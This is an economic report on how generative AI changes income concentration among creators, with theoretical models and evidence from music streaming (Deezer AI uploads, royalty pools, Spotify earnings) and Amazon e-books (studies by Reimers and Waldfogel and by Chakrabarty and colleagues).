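New entrants are likely to hurt mid-level sellers most, because those sellers compete with many new works that are about as good as theirs. Stars lose less, although a few newcomers will join or replace them. Most people at the bottom will earn very little, but some who could not previously have afforded to try will succeed.

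### Weaker sellers catch up

Several experiments have found that AI helps weaker workers more than stronger ones. In Rosen's theory, a smaller skill gap reduces the star's advantage. The two performers in the earlier example have talents of 1.0 and 1.1 and earn 0.125 and 0.180. If AI raises the weaker performer's talent to 1.05 and nothing else changes, that performer's income rises to 0.151, and the stronger performer's income lead falls from 44% to 19%.

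But if many performers improve, the supply of good music increases and the price of a unit of quality falls. Suppose it falls from 1 to 0.95. The weaker performer then earns 0.124, about the same as at the start, and the stronger performer earns 0.149, 17% less than at the start. The weaker performer's listeners get a better concert for almost the same ticket price. Skill compression can therefore make incomes more equal without making weaker sellers richer.

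Stars lose less if buyers choose them for reasons other than quality, as in Adler's theory. Their audience is then a complementary asset, something scarce that people need to earn money from cheap output. Catalogues, brands and computing power are also complementary assets. Chen and Meng (2026) argue in *When AI Levels the Playing Field* that AI narrows differences in skill but moves income towards the owners of such assets, so overall inequality may rise. In their model, the outcome depends partly on whether a few companies control the AI or anyone can buy it as a commodity, and partly on how much of their profits employers share with workers.

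The gap can also narrow because the best creators do worse work. *Better Technology, Worse Motivation* (Chen, Gong and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with professional illustrators that AI sped up the early stages of a picture but reduced the benefit of spending longer on it. A significant number of the illustrators accepted lower final quality to save time.

AI's effect on a star also depends on the star's skills. Yan, Chen and Raghunathan, cited by Chaimanowong, argue that AI lets creators spend less effort on execution and more on ideas. A painter whose main strength is technique would then lose much of their advantage, while one with unusually good ideas could move further ahead.

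### Stars produce more

Even the most popular novelist can write only so many books. Suppose one writes a book a year and sells 100,000 copies. With AI, the novelist writes three a year, and each sells 60,000 copies because fans don't have time to read them all. Annual sales rise to 180,000. If readers don't buy more books in total, other authors lose 80,000 sales. Those authors probably include many who write similar books and are somewhat less popular.

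Actors and singers can also license their voice or likeness, which lets a company produce an audiobook or advertisement without bringing them into a studio. Famous performers gain most, because a company has little reason to pay for the voice of someone its customers don't recognise.

AI mainly cuts the cost of making things, but AI dubbing cuts the cost of distributing an existing performance in other languages, which should increase concentration. A popular Spanish-speaking presenter could reach viewers in Korea and compete with presenters there, much as videotape let national shows replace local ones.

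Stars may be slow to adopt AI. Reimers and Waldfogel found that authors whose earlier books attracted fewer readers were more likely to adopt it. Authors who were already publishing before AI writing tools spread have released more books since 2023, but most of them are not stars, so this is only weak evidence that stars are producing more.

### Buyers find it harder to search

More works can make buyers worse off if they have to look through too many bad ones. Suppose a suitable picture is worth $6 more to a buyer than its price, and examining each picture takes $1 worth of time. If 500 of 1,000 pictures are suitable, the buyer examines two on average and comes out $4 ahead. Then 5,000 AI pictures are added, of which 100 are suitable. The market now has 600 suitable pictures, but they are only one in ten, so an average search takes $10 worth of time and is no longer worthwhile for a $6 gain.

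A buyer who already knows an artist can skip the search. Before the AI pictures arrived, a buyer would have searched even if the familiar artist's picture was worth $3 more to the buyer than its price. Now the same buyer will choose the familiar artist. Buyers who know no artists may leave the market altogether. Known sellers gain, and equally good sellers without an audience lose.

*Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) models this kind of congestion. In the model, people decide whether to visit a platform, then face a search cost and look at works at random. AI works attract buyers by adding variety, but if they are worse on average than human works, they also make each search less rewarding. The market shrinks when the loss in average quality outweighs the gain in variety. If AI works are nearly as good as human ones, or better, sales grow. Total sales rose in the stock-image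 marketplace that Goldberg and Lam studied, so congestion does not always shrink the market.

Real buyers rarely search at random, because platforms rank and recommend works. Good recommendations could remove much of the congestion, but recommendations based on past popularity would direct even more buyers to creators who are already well known. Strauss and colleagues argue that AI will not reduce concentration online unless the algorithms that distribute attention change. Their data on creators' earnings are consistent with this view but, as they acknowledge, do not show that algorithms caused the inequality.

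### A market split between cheap and premium work

Several of these effects appear together in a model by Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Generative AI as a Non-Convex Supply Shock*. It predicts a market with cheap AI works at one end, expensive human works at the other and very little in between. It makes the following assumptions:

- Making a work with AI costs 5% of what it costs a human, plus a small fixed cost.
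- AI can reach only 65% of human quality.
- AI improves quickly at technical skills and slowly at creative ones, and humans learn new skills more slowly still.
- Some buyers are willing to pay much more for quality than others.
- Every additional AI work makes searching harder for all buyers, including those who want human work.

Human work that is only slightly better than AI work costs far more to make, but buyers will pay only a little extra for it, so its creators do better by switching to AI. The least skilled creators leave the market, and only those whose work is much better than AI's continue to produce it themselves.

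Zhang and Zhang also ran a simulation with 50 human creators, three AI models and 1,000 consumers. The number of active human creators fell almost to zero, then recovered to nine (18%). Those who remained had shifted from technical towards creative work. Market concentration rose from the level expected with more than 50 equal sellers to the level expected with about seven, which Zhang and Zhang attribute to the dominance of the AI models.

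A simpler version of the model, without gradual learning or bankruptcy, gives a much milder result. The share of consumers who buy human work falls from 14.4% to 12.8% and the price of that work falls from 2.32 to 2.00, so human creators' total revenue drops by about 23%. Most AI works go to people who previously bought nothing. The prediction therefore depends heavily on how quickly creators adapt and how long they can survive on a low income.

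The split-market model is theory rather than evidence, because its creators and consumers are simulated. Zhang and Zhang also used a search algorithm to find settings in which some human creators survived, so the 18% survival rate is not a forecast. The model's limit on AI quality is also doubtful, because Chakrabarty and colleagues found that readers preferred text from AI trained on an author's books to text by professionally trained writers. If AI quality rose above 65% in the model, more skilled human creators would also fall into the empty middle. The model also leaves out buyers who value a work because a human made it.

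### What to look for in the evidence

The table below gives the likely result of each effect on its own. "Top share" means the share of a fixed number of sellers, such as the top 100. Middle incomes fall in three of the four rows, so a fall alone does not show which effect is strongest. Changes in the top share and the number of sellers are more informative.

| Effect of cheap production | Top share | Middle incomes | Number of sellers |
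|---|---|---|---|
| More people enter | Steady or slightly lower | Fall | Rises |
| Weaker sellers catch up | Falls, unless buyers choose by name or audience | Rise relative to the top, but may not rise in money terms | Rises |
| Stars produce more | Rises | Fall | Steady or lower |
| Buyers find it harder to search | Rises | Fall, except for sellers with a loyal audience | Falls as unknown sellers give up |

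## Music streaming: AI uploads and the shared royalty pool

Most streaming services pool their subscription money and divide it by share of total streams, so every AI track that earns royalties slightly reduces what everyone else earns. Listening was already very concentrated before AI tracks arrived, and so far they account for a small part of it.

### Concentration before AI

A study of British musicians' earnings, published by the Intellectual Property Office (2021), used UK streaming data from one month, roughly October, in each year from 2014 to 2020. The top 1% of artists took 78–80% of streams and the top 10% took 98%. The share of the top 0.1% stayed between 39% and 43%, declining modestly after 2016.

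These percentages barely changed while the number of artists releasing music doubled, from 200,000 in 2014 to 400,000 in 2020, according to the CMA, Britain's competition regulator. If the number of artists with any streams also doubled, the top 1% included twice as many artists by the end, so the share going to a fixed number of top artists must have fallen.

Few artists could live on their streams. The British researchers suggest that an artist who also has foreign streams and other income needs roughly a million UK streams a month, at minimum, to make a sustainable living. In October 2020, 1,723 artists reached that level, of whom perhaps 720 were British. New artists also faced growing competition from old recordings. Among the most popular 0.1% of tracks, music up to a year old had about as many streams as older music in 2015, but less than half as many by 2020.

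Luminate's *2025 Year-End Music Report* (2026) counts 253 million tracks on streaming services worldwide, 37.9 million more than a year earlier.

| Streams in 2025 | Number of tracks | Share of all tracks |
|---|---|---|
| 0–10 | 120.5 million | 48% |
| 11–100 | 62.6 million | 25% |
| 101–1,000 | 40.7 million | 16% |
| 1,000–1 million | 28.8 million | 11% |
| More than 1 million | 554,000 | 0.2% |

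About 88% of tracks had no more than 1,000 streams. Even if each had reached the top of its stream-count band, together they would have had less than 1% of the year's 5.1 trillion streams. Tracks with between 1 million and 50 million streams accounted for almost half of all streams. AI has probably added to the growth in the number of tracks, but it did not start it. Deezer (2023), a French streaming service, reported that its catalogue had grown from 90 million to over 200 million pieces of content in two years.

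Concentration also differs between genres. Luminate's Gini coefficients for leading artists in the United States are 0.79 for country, 0.75 for pop and 0.54 for electronic and dance music. The coefficient tends to be lower in genres where more listeners say they discover new artists before their friends do. This fits Adler's theory, since these listeners seem to care less about following artists who are already popular. However, it is a correlation across a handful of genres, and rock is an exception.

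### Is the middle growing?

Spotify (2026) argues that streaming has made a career in music possible for more people. Spotify paid the music industry more than $11 billion in 2025, and more than 13,800 artists each generated at least $100,000 in royalties. The artist ranked 100,000th generated more than $7,300, compared with about $350 for the artist at that rank in 2015. Spotify pays these royalties to rights holders and does not know how much reaches the artists.

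In other figures from the same data, top artists seem to have gained more. According to Music Business Worldwide's *80 artists generated $10M+ each from Spotify last year* (2026), the number of artists generating over $100,000 a year from Spotify rose by 220% between 2017 and 2025, while the number generating over $10 million rose by 700%, from 10 to 80.

The faster growth at $10 million does not mean that top artists pulled away from the rest. If every artist's royalties had tripled since 2017, inequality would be unchanged, but everyone who earned more than $3.3 million that year would now be above $10 million. The published counts imply that there were almost 90 such artists, so the number above $10 million would have risen almost ninefold.

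Comparing artists at the same rank avoids this problem. The 2017 figures below are estimates based on the assumption that incomes follow the Pareto formula between one published threshold and the next.

| Rank on Spotify | Royalties in 2017 (estimated) | Royalties in 2025 | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80th | $3.6 million | $10 million | 2.8 times |
| 1,540th | $290,000 | $1 million | 3.5 times |
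| 13,800th | $20,500 | $100,000 | 4.9 times |
| 81,100th | $1,200 | $10,000 | 8.2 times |

Royalties grew faster for lower-ranked artists. The 80th artist generated about 2,900 times as much as the 81,100th in 2017, and about 1,000 times as much in 2025. These figures support Spotify's claim about the middle, at least for the 81,100 most successful artists on its own service. Some of the growth must have come from listeners switching to Spotify from other ways of buying music, and that part would not have made those artists richer overall.

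Critics are more concerned about everyone below that level. About 13 million people have uploaded at least one track to Spotify, and only 0.62% of them generated $10,000 or more in 2025. Spotify replies that most uploaders are not pursuing a career. It estimates that there are 250,000 professional or aspiring professional artists, of whom more than 30% passed $10,000. But one of the two counts behind that estimate includes only artists who average at least 10,000 monthly listeners. That count leaves out people who wanted a career but didn't find an audience, which makes the success rate look better.

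Mulligan (2026), in *Atomised concentration*, writes that the major labels are losing market share, yet small independent artists and labels find it harder than before to grow large. Both can be true if the lost share goes to a few medium-sized companies, or spreads so thinly over millions of artists that none gains much.

Spotify also says that more artists now generate $100,000 a year on its service than were stocked in record shops at the height of the CD era. The number of artists stocked doesn't show how much each one earned, so this comparison cannot show whether earnings were more concentrated then. The British researchers also wanted to compare the two periods but struggled to get comparable data for the earlier one. They found no evidence that recordings had ever given large numbers of musicians a substantial income.

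### How much AI music people upload and play

Deezer publishes unusually detailed figures on AI music. In November 2025 it was receiving 50,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day, or 34% of all deliveries, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Music streaming platforms now host quarter of a BILLION tracks* (2026). By October 2026 it was receiving nearly 90,000 a day, and they made up more than half of deliveries on peak days, according to the company's *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (Wendel, 2026).

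These tracks account for only 1–3% of streams on Deezer, and up to 85% of the streams of AI tracks in 2025 were fraudulent. Typically, a fraudster uploads many tracks and runs software that plays them to collect a share of the royalty pool. AI makes this easier because the fraudster can cheaply generate thousands of tracks and spread the plays among them, so that no single track attracts much notice. Deezer excludes the fraudulent streams it detects from royalty payments. If 85% of current AI-track streams are fraudulent, real listening to AI music makes up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

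Deezer's figures may not be typical of the industry. It keeps the AI tracks it detects out of its recommendations and editorial playlists, so its subscribers probably hear fewer of them than they would elsewhere. Its software may also miss some AI tracks. Deezer also has a commercial interest in the subject, because it has been selling its detection technology to other music companies since January 2026 (Deezer, 2026).

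The playlists of people who move to Deezer provide some evidence about AI music on other services. *Deezer-Ipsos Survey* (Wendel, 2026) found that nearly 57% of more than 53,000 people who joined in October 2026 already had at least one fully AI-generated track in their playlists. In the accompanying survey, 74% of streaming users thought they had none. AI music has reached many people, but one track in a large collection may account for very little of what they play.

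### How the pool spreads the loss

Under a pro-rata pool, each artist's streams earn

pool × (artist's streams / all paid streams)

Suppose the pool is $1 million and listeners stream tracks 100 million times, so each stream earns one cent. Stars get 40 million of the streams, makers of background music get 10 million, and all other artists get 50 million. AI tracks then take 3% of paid streams.

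| | Before AI | AI takes 3% from everyone | AI takes only from background music |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stars | $400,000 | $388,000 | $400,000 |
| Makers of background music | $100,000 | $97,000 | $70,000 |
| Other human artists | $500,000 | $485,000 | $500,000 |
| AI uploaders | $0 | $30,000 | $30,000 |
| Stars' share of human income | 40% | 40% | 41% |

In the middle column, every human artist loses 3%, so the stars' share of human income does not change. The loss is the same if software adds AI streams on top of normal listening, because the same pool is then split across more streams. A 3% cut matters more to someone who barely makes a living than to a star, but it does not make human artists' incomes more unequal.

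In the last column, listeners play AI tracks instead of human-made background music. Its makers lose 30% of their income and nobody else loses anything. Even so, the stars' share rises by only about one percentage point.

The loss on Deezer is probably much smaller than 3%. If Deezer excludes 85% of AI streams as fraud, AI tracks receive between about 0.15% and 0.5% of the pool. An artist who would otherwise have earned $1,000 loses between about $1.50 and $5. The loss would be larger on a service that detected less of the fraud.

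### Does AI replace particular artists?

AI is likely to replace human artists in background music because people often choose it for a mood and may not know who made it. In the Deezer and Ipsos survey from 2025, 97% of people could not tell AI music from human music in a blind test of three songs. Yet 44% of American listeners told Luminate that they would be less interested in a song if they knew generative AI had produced it. Labeling AI songs could therefore protect some human artists, though labels would probably matter less to people playing music to sleep or study.

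Platforms also have a reason to supply this kind of audio themselves. As part of its payment rules, Deezer (2023) planned to replace noise recordings, such as the sound of rain, with its own content and leave that content out of the royalty pool. This would have taken all the royalties from people who upload noise and left more for everyone else. The plan was not about AI, but generative AI would let a platform do the same with music at little cost.

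The overall figures do not yet suggest that AI tracks are replacing human music on a large scale. Luminate (2026) concluded in July that individual AI tracks had not yet had a profound, lasting effect on what people listen to. In 2025, the number of tracks with at least 1,000 streams rose by 1.9 million, and the number with at least 10 million rose by 6,800. But these totals include AI tracks, and makers of background music could lose much of their audience without much effect on a market of 5.1 trillion streams. A better test would follow the same human artists over time and compare those in genres with many AI tracks to those in genres with few.

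### AI tracks on the charts

A few AI acts have had hits. In 2025 Xania Monet, an AI singer created by the Mississippi poet Telisha Jones, became the first AI act on a Billboard radio chart with "How Was I Supposed to Know?", which reached the top 30 for adult R&B. Jones reportedly received a $3 million advance. Breaking Rust, an AI country act, topped Billboard's chart of country song downloads with "Walk My Walk".

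Reaching number one on that chart now takes few sales. "Walk My Walk" sold about 2,500 copies in the week it reached number one. The number one in the same week a year earlier sold 5,200, and the one in 2020 sold 11,100. Of the prominent AI acts Luminate examined, only Xania Monet ranked in the top 3% of artists in the United States.

The five most-streamed AI songs together had less than 0.02% of global streams in the first 24 weeks of 2026, according to Luminate's *Midyear Report* (2026). The most popular, "Papaoutai (Afro Soul)" by Chill77, Unjaps and Mikeeysmind, had about 228 million streams worldwide and ranked 282nd. The second ranked 2,185th, and the other three were all below 8,000th. Luminate's list also includes songs that people made with some help from AI, so not all of these streams went to fully generated music.

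If AI acts become stars, listening could become more concentrated, since a few acts would have large audiences while millions of other AI tracks had almost none. The stars' income would go to the people and companies behind them.

### The forecast for 2028

The best-known estimate of future losses is much larger than anything in the streaming data so far. CISAC, the international confederation of societies that collect royalties for songwriters and other creators, and the consultancy PMP Strategy estimate that nearly 25% of music creators' revenue, or as much as €4 billion, is at risk by 2028, as Wendel reports.

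This is an industry forecast in which companies including Deezer participated. CISAC's members would benefit from stronger rules on payment for AI music, and Deezer sells a product that detects AI music. Creators will also not necessarily lose the whole amount "at risk", since some may earn money from licensing deals with AI companies.

Deezer's current figures do not support a loss of a quarter of human creators' streaming income. For dilution alone to cause that loss, AI tracks would have to take a quarter of all paid streams. That is about eight times Deezer's highest figure for AI streams, and more than 50 times the share left after removing fraud at the 85% rate. The forecast could still prove right if listening to AI music grows very quickly, or if creators lose a lot of income outside streaming, for example from music for advertisements and films.

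### Who gains from different payment rules

Streaming services have changed their payment rules partly to keep spam from taking money out of the pool. Since early 2024, Spotify has paid royalties only on tracks with at least 1,000 streams in the previous 12 months. It said these tracks already had 99.5% of streams, so they gain about 0.5%. An artist who earned $100,000 gets roughly $500 more, and someone with a single track and 900 streams loses $9, assuming one cent per stream.

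The threshold makes it less profitable to upload huge numbers of tracks that each get a few plays. A fraudster who spread a million fake streams over 2,000 tracks, at 500 each, would earn nothing, but would be paid in full if they used 500 tracks, at 2,000 each. The threshold therefore works best alongside software that detects fraud. According to Music Business Worldwide, the music company Believe objects that rules like this take money from rising artists and give it to established ones.

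Deezer's 2023 rules favour established artists more strongly. They double the weight of streams for artists with at least 1,000 streams a month from at least 500 listeners, and give another boost to songs that fans actively engage with. Suppose that artists who qualify for the first boost have 90% of streams. Doubling the weight of those streams raises these artists' share of the pool from 90% to 94.7%, a gain of about 5%. Everyone else's share falls from 10% to 5.3%, so they lose almost half their income. That group would include many AI spammers, but also many new musicians.

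A user-centric model instead divides each subscriber's payment only among the artists that person plays. Suppose two subscribers each contribute $7 to royalties. One plays a pop star 900 times and the other plays a jazz trio 100 times. A pro-rata pool would pay the star $12.60 and the trio $1.40, while a user-centric model would pay each $7.

Blas (2025) argues that the pro-rata pool disadvantages niche genres and less popular artists. It does in the example, but only because the jazz fan listens less. If the jazz fan had played 900 tracks and the pop fan 100, switching to the user-centric model would reduce the trio's income. That model helps artists whose fans play relatively little music in total, and those artists are not always the less popular ones.

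A user-centric system also removes much of the profit from fraud. Suppose a fraudster pays $10 for a subscription and has software play their own tracks 20,000 times in a month. At one cent per stream, a pro-rata pool pays about $200. A user-centric system can pay back no more than the $7 the account contributed, so the fraudster loses money. Deezer's chief executive, Alexis Lanternier, makes this argument in MusicRadar's *We want your subscription to go to the artist you listen to*. Fraud could still be profitable if someone took over other people's accounts.

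Honest listening to AI music would also affect human artists differently. AI tracks would earn money only from the fees of subscribers who play them, so an artist whose fans never play AI music would lose nothing. The human artists those subscribers also play would lose money, and they may well make similar music.

In December 2026 Deezer's CEO, Lanternier, said the company could move to a fully user-centric model by the end of 2027. *Deezer-CEO will bis Ende 2027 auf User Centric umstellen können* (Schlinger, 2026) reports that a third of Deezer's label partners have agreed. Lanternier describes the 2023 rules as an intermediate step, taken because an immediate switch would have had large financial effects. He says Deezer has no financial incentive to change because it will still pay out 70% of its revenue.

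Deezer needs the consent of rights holders, and those whose artists attract the listeners who stream the most stand to lose. *Deezer veut changer la façon dont les artistes sont payés* (Belfiore, 2026) reports that Deezer already distributes about a third of its royalties this way, after nearly ten years of trying to persuade rights holders. The major labels have not confirmed the 2027 date.

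## Books: more titles, less revenue for each

AI-generated content has a larger share of the e-book market than of music streaming. More than half of the e-books released on Amazon in 2025 contained AI-generated text. Among self-published novels released since 2023, those with a lot of AI-generated text now account for about a fifth of sales.

Two large studies reach different conclusions about how this has affected human authors, largely because they measured different things. Reimers and Waldfogel found that readers use human-written books about as much as before. *Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books* (Chakrabarty, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found that novels with no AI text now earn less.

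### How many new books contain AI text

Reimers and Waldfogel used Amazon's search-page counts of e-books by category and month to estimate that releases rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to over 300,000 in late 2025. Releases in the busiest month of each year grew about ninefold in travel and fivefold in self-help, but only threefold in romance. The economists had expected romance to attract the most AI writing, according to a press report quoted in FlowingData's *generated book slop* (2026). In a survey described in the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, British novelists also thought romance authors were the most threatened.

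The counts are approximate because Amazon rounds large search results to the nearest 10,000. Amazon said its own data showed less growth but would not share its figures. Registrations of ISBNs, the standard identification numbers for books, did not surge up to 2024, though many self-published authors never get one. But in 2025, the number of self-published American titles with an ISBN rose by 39%, to more than 3.5 million, according to figures cited by Chakrabarty and colleagues.

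Reimers and Waldfogel ran 1,000-word previews of 48,193 randomly chosen titles through Pangram, a commercial AI detector. The share with AI text was close to zero before 2023, then rose to 23% in 2023, 34% in 2024 and 53% in 2025. These shares fit the growth in releases. If AI accounted for all of the tripling in releases since 2022, two thirds of new books would be AI books. The detected share passed 60% during 2025, so the overall share is probably about right, even if the detector misjudges some individual books. According to *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026), detectors' accuracy varies sharply with how the text was produced.

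### Using ratings to measure readership

Amazon does not publish sales figures, so Reimers and Waldfogel used the number of people who had rated each book as a proxy for its sales. They checked this proxy against sales estimates for older e-books. The correlation between the logarithms of ratings and sales was almost 0.4 a month after release and 0.6 after seven months. The number of ratings is therefore good enough for comparing large groups of books, but not for judging a single title.

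Older books have had longer to collect ratings. To allow for this, Reimers and Waldfogel recorded each book's ratings in February 2026 and again in April, which showed how quickly ratings grow at each age. They then projected each book's ratings to six years after its release. For example, if six-month-old books typically have a quarter of the ratings they will have six years after release, one with 10 ratings would count as having 40. The projection is least certain for the newest books, which include many of the AI titles.

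Books with AI text had 61% fewer projected ratings than other books released in the same category and month, and their average star rating was 0.2 lower. Most of the gap in the number of ratings arises because less successful and less experienced authors are more likely to use AI. More than 40% of recent books by authors who debuted in 2023 or later contained AI text, compared with about 10% of recent books by authors who debuted earlier. When Reimers and Waldfogel compared books by the same author, those with AI text had about 35% fewer ratings in 2023 and 29% fewer in 2025.

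The January version of the study found that the top 100 releases in each category and month were no more widely read than before, but the next thousand were more widely read. The May revision found no improvement in the top 200. Beyond rank 600, a book at a given rank had about 12% more ratings in a category with 10% more releases. The authors who used to hold those ranks didn't necessarily gain readers, because the book that would once have ranked 700th may now rank 900th, with an AI book in its old place.

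*AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products* (Reimers and Waldfogel, 2026), the latest version of the study, finds that authors who debuted before 2023 still release about as many books without AI text as they used to. The additional books these authors release therefore seem to contain AI text.

This is evidence against crowd-out, at least in the number of books. It is weaker evidence about income, since an author can still publish as often as before while earning less from each book. The analysis also combines all authors who debuted at the same time, so it can't show whether some stopped writing while others wrote more.

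### Why the estimated gain for readers shrank

Reimers and Waldfogel also estimated consumer surplus, which is how much more readers would be willing to pay for books than they actually pay. In the January version of their paper, they estimated that AI books could raise it by a quarter to a half in the long run. In the latest abstract, they write that AI books raised it "only modestly".

| Version | What it compares | Change in consumer surplus |
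|---|---|---|
| January 2026 | As many releases as before, at the lower average quality | −13% |
| January 2026 | Actual growth, from 3.6 million releases in 2020–22 to 6.7 million in 2023–25 | +21% |
| January 2026 | Three times as many releases as before | +53% |
| May 2026 | All 2023 releases against only those without AI text | +0.4% |
| May 2026 | All 2024 releases against only those without AI text | +3.3% |
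| May 2026 | All 2025 releases against only those without AI text | +7.2% |

The two versions address different questions. The January version compared a market like that of 2020–22 with a hypothetical one in which every existing book had come out under conditions like those of 2023–25. It attributed the whole increase in releases to AI, and its highest estimate assumed that output would stay at its peak.

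The May revision calculates how much value readers would lose if the books containing AI text were removed from a single year's releases. The loss is small because most of those books have few readers.

The new question does not explain the whole change. *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), a summary by the study's publisher, the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses the January scenarios but gives much smaller gains, about 5% for the actual growth in releases and 10% for a tripling. It gives no reason for the lower figures.

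The 7.2% gain is the best current estimate for 2025, but it depends on an assumption about how willing readers are to replace one book with another. Under other plausible assumptions, Reimers and Waldfogel found gains from 3.2% to 9.8%. The calculation also assumes that human authors would have released the same books if AI had not existed. A gain for readers does not necessarily bring authors more money, because readers can benefit from a wider choice without spending more.

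### What self-published novels earn

Chakrabarty and colleagues, including the researchers who tested readers' preferences for AI-written prose, had daily sales data from one of the five largest publishers. Their final random sample contained 14,419 self-published genre novels released on Amazon between January 2023 and March 2026, excluding titles with almost no sales.

Each book was classified by the share of passages in its full text that Pangram, an AI-text detector, flagged. Books with more than 25% of passages flagged were classed as having "substantial" AI text. None of the books had a disclosure saying whether they contained AI text. Amazon requires authors to tell the company about AI-generated text but does not pass this information on to readers.

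| | No AI text | Light AI text (up to 25%) | Substantial AI text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of titles | 62.9% | 17.1% | 20.0% |
| Share of copies sold around launch | 71.7% | 16.2% | 12.1% |
| Share of revenue around launch | 72.5% | 16.2% | 11.3% |
| Share of the top 5% by early sales | 73% | 17% | 10% |
| Share of all sales in spring 2026 | about 60% | about 19% | about 20% |

The first four rows cover the whole period, while the last covers only the most recent quarter. The sales share of books with substantial AI text has grown quickly from almost nothing in early 2023. But these books do not have a fifth of the whole e-book market, because the sample leaves out books released before 2023 and almost all books from traditional publishers.

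The 25% cutoff is arbitrary, but it makes little difference to the pattern. With a cutoff of 50%, AI books make up 15% of titles and earn 7.1% of revenue.

### Why the 38-fold growth is misleading

Between the first quarter of 2023 and early 2026, the number of released titles in the sample grew 38-fold, the number of titles selling in a quarter grew 19-fold, and quarterly revenue grew only about ninefold. Revenue per selling title therefore fell by more than half.

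Much of this follows from starting the sample in January 2023. Amazon already sold a huge number of older novels, but the first quarter's catalogue includes only books released that quarter. If authors had released 1,000 novels every quarter, the catalogue would still have grown 13-fold by early 2026.

Revenue per title would also have fallen because books usually sell best when they are new. Suppose the same number of novels come out each quarter, and each earns $100 in its first quarter and $20 in each later one. In the sample's first quarter, all the novels are new, so the average is $100. By the thirteenth quarter, only one novel in 13 is new, and the average has fallen to about $26, even though new novels still earn $100.

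Chakrabarty and colleagues avoid this problem by also comparing books at the same age. For each book, they add up revenue from pre-orders, the release day and the next 90 days. This launch revenue per selling book was lower for 2025 releases than for 2023 releases in six of eight genres.

Among books with no AI text, launch revenue per book fell in seven of eight genres. This is the most important result for human authors, because poor sales of AI books cannot explain a fall in an average that excludes them. The exception was fantasy, supernatural and horror, where revenue per book rose by 35%. AI text had spread latest and least in that genre.

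Launch revenue per book rose in 2024 for all three groups, then fell below its 2023 level in 2025. AI text was already spreading in 2024, so something else must also have affected revenue.

### Other possible causes

The study is observational, so it cannot prove that AI books caused the fall. Fantasy may have done well because more people wanted to read fantasy, and a single genre is a weak comparison group.

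Chakrabarty and colleagues also ranked the sampled books in each genre and compared the top 25 places. Where AI books were rarest, books with no AI text held about 88% of these places, compared with 63% where AI books were most common. Some of this difference would appear even if the rankings were random, since a group with more titles would hold more places. The rankings also cover only the sampled books, so the top 25 is not Amazon's bestseller list.

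Human-written books' lead over AI books in share of sales was 8.5 percentage points smaller in genres where more titles were available through Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's e-book subscription. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unknown author, which may help AI books find readers. But the data do not separate borrowed copies from purchases, and the researchers calculated revenue by multiplying copies by price, so authors' earnings may have changed by a different amount.

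Detection errors could also affect the result. Chakrabarty and colleagues cite tests in which Pangram wrongly flagged 0.04% of human texts and missed 0.14% of AI texts, but it may miss more in heavily edited text. If the undetected AI books sold badly, they would lower average revenue in the group classified as having no AI text.

Less successful authors adopt AI more often, so those who don't should be stronger on average than before. That would probably raise their revenue per book, but their books earned less, which makes dilution a more convincing explanation.

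### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Reimers and Waldfogel studied all kinds of e-books on Amazon, including non-fiction and traditionally published books, so self-published genre novels could earn less even if the average human-written book was doing as well as before.

The studies also measured different things. A novelist who cuts the price of a book from $4.99 to $2.99 might keep the same number of readers and ratings but lose 40% of the revenue. Because Reimers and Waldfogel averaged the logarithm of ratings, a 10% fall counts the same for a bestseller as for an obscure book, whereas average revenue depends much more on the bestsellers.

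The classification of some books also depended on how much of the text was scanned. A novel with a human-written opening and AI-written later chapters could pass as human-written in a 1,000-word preview but not in a full-text scan.

Both findings can be true. The sales data cover only one part of the market, but they are better evidence about authors' income than ratings are.

### Who earns money from AI books

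Chakrabarty and colleagues tracked 824 author names after their first book with substantial AI text. More than half released no further books of this kind during the study. Of the 385 that did, 287 published more books per month than before. The most productive quarter of the 385 released 60.5% of the group's later AI books.

Publishing more books does not reliably bring in more money. Reimers and Waldfogel found one author whose 456 titles had only 37 ratings in total. In *AI-Assisted Writing*, Krass mentions Bill Johns, who has put 445 ChatGPT-written books on sale, some of which have never sold a copy. Coral Hart used AI to publish 200 romance novels in a year and reportedly sold about 50,000 copies, an average of about 250 per book.

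The highest earners in the study relied on a few successful books. One author name brought in $1.7 million from eight AI-assisted titles in a year. The best-selling AI-assisted novel sold about 80,000 copies in its first year, more than all of Hart's 200 books combined, and brought in $643,000. These amounts are what readers spent, before Amazon took its share.

Such hits suggest that earnings from AI books are very unequal, but they don't show what share of the total goes to the top sellers. Pen names also hide some of the concentration. Hart published under 21 names, so a study like this would count her as 21 authors with about ten books each.

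AI-assisted bestsellers contain more rare phrases from existing books than other bestsellers do. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five books in Google's index and nowhere in a large sample of web pages. Such phrases made up 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning novels with substantial AI text, compared with 38% in the 50 top-earning novels without any and 19% in award-winning fiction. Among the top-earning AI novels, those with more of these phrases tended to earn more, although this does not show that the phrases increased sales.

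Frequent releases may also help authors get noticed. Hart believes that Amazon's algorithm favours authors who publish at least once a month, according to Slashdot's *AI-Generated Books Confront Publishing Industry With Big Questions* (2026). Amazon limits how many books an author can upload, to three a day according to Rogelberg's *‘They’re likely to get squeezed’* (2026) and ten a week according to Krass. Even the lower limit allows 520 books a year.

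### Bestsellers and the middle of the market

E-book readership is very concentrated. In each category and month, the most-rated tenth of titles released between 2020 and 2025 averaged 1,013 ratings, according to the January figures from Reimers and Waldfogel. The next tenth averaged 75 and the third averaged 24, so the top tenth received about 90% of all ratings.

Sales data show a similar pattern. Chakrabarty and colleagues used a panel of about 500,000 titles that account for at least 95% of the e-books sold each day. More than ten million e-books came out between 2020 and 2025 alone, so fewer than 5% of titles make almost all the sales. Both figures combine traditionally published and self-published e-books and exclude print, so they measure concentration across the e-book market rather than within traditional publishing.

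AI books have so far competed less with bestsellers than with lower-ranked books. They make up a fifth of the sampled novels but only a tenth of the top 5%. Lower-ranked books gained readers while the top 200 in each category and month did not, so the top 200's share of readers probably fell slightly, as expected when more people enter the market. The economics blog Conversable Economist notes that a large share of book sales is in the middle range, where some AI books are now succeeding.

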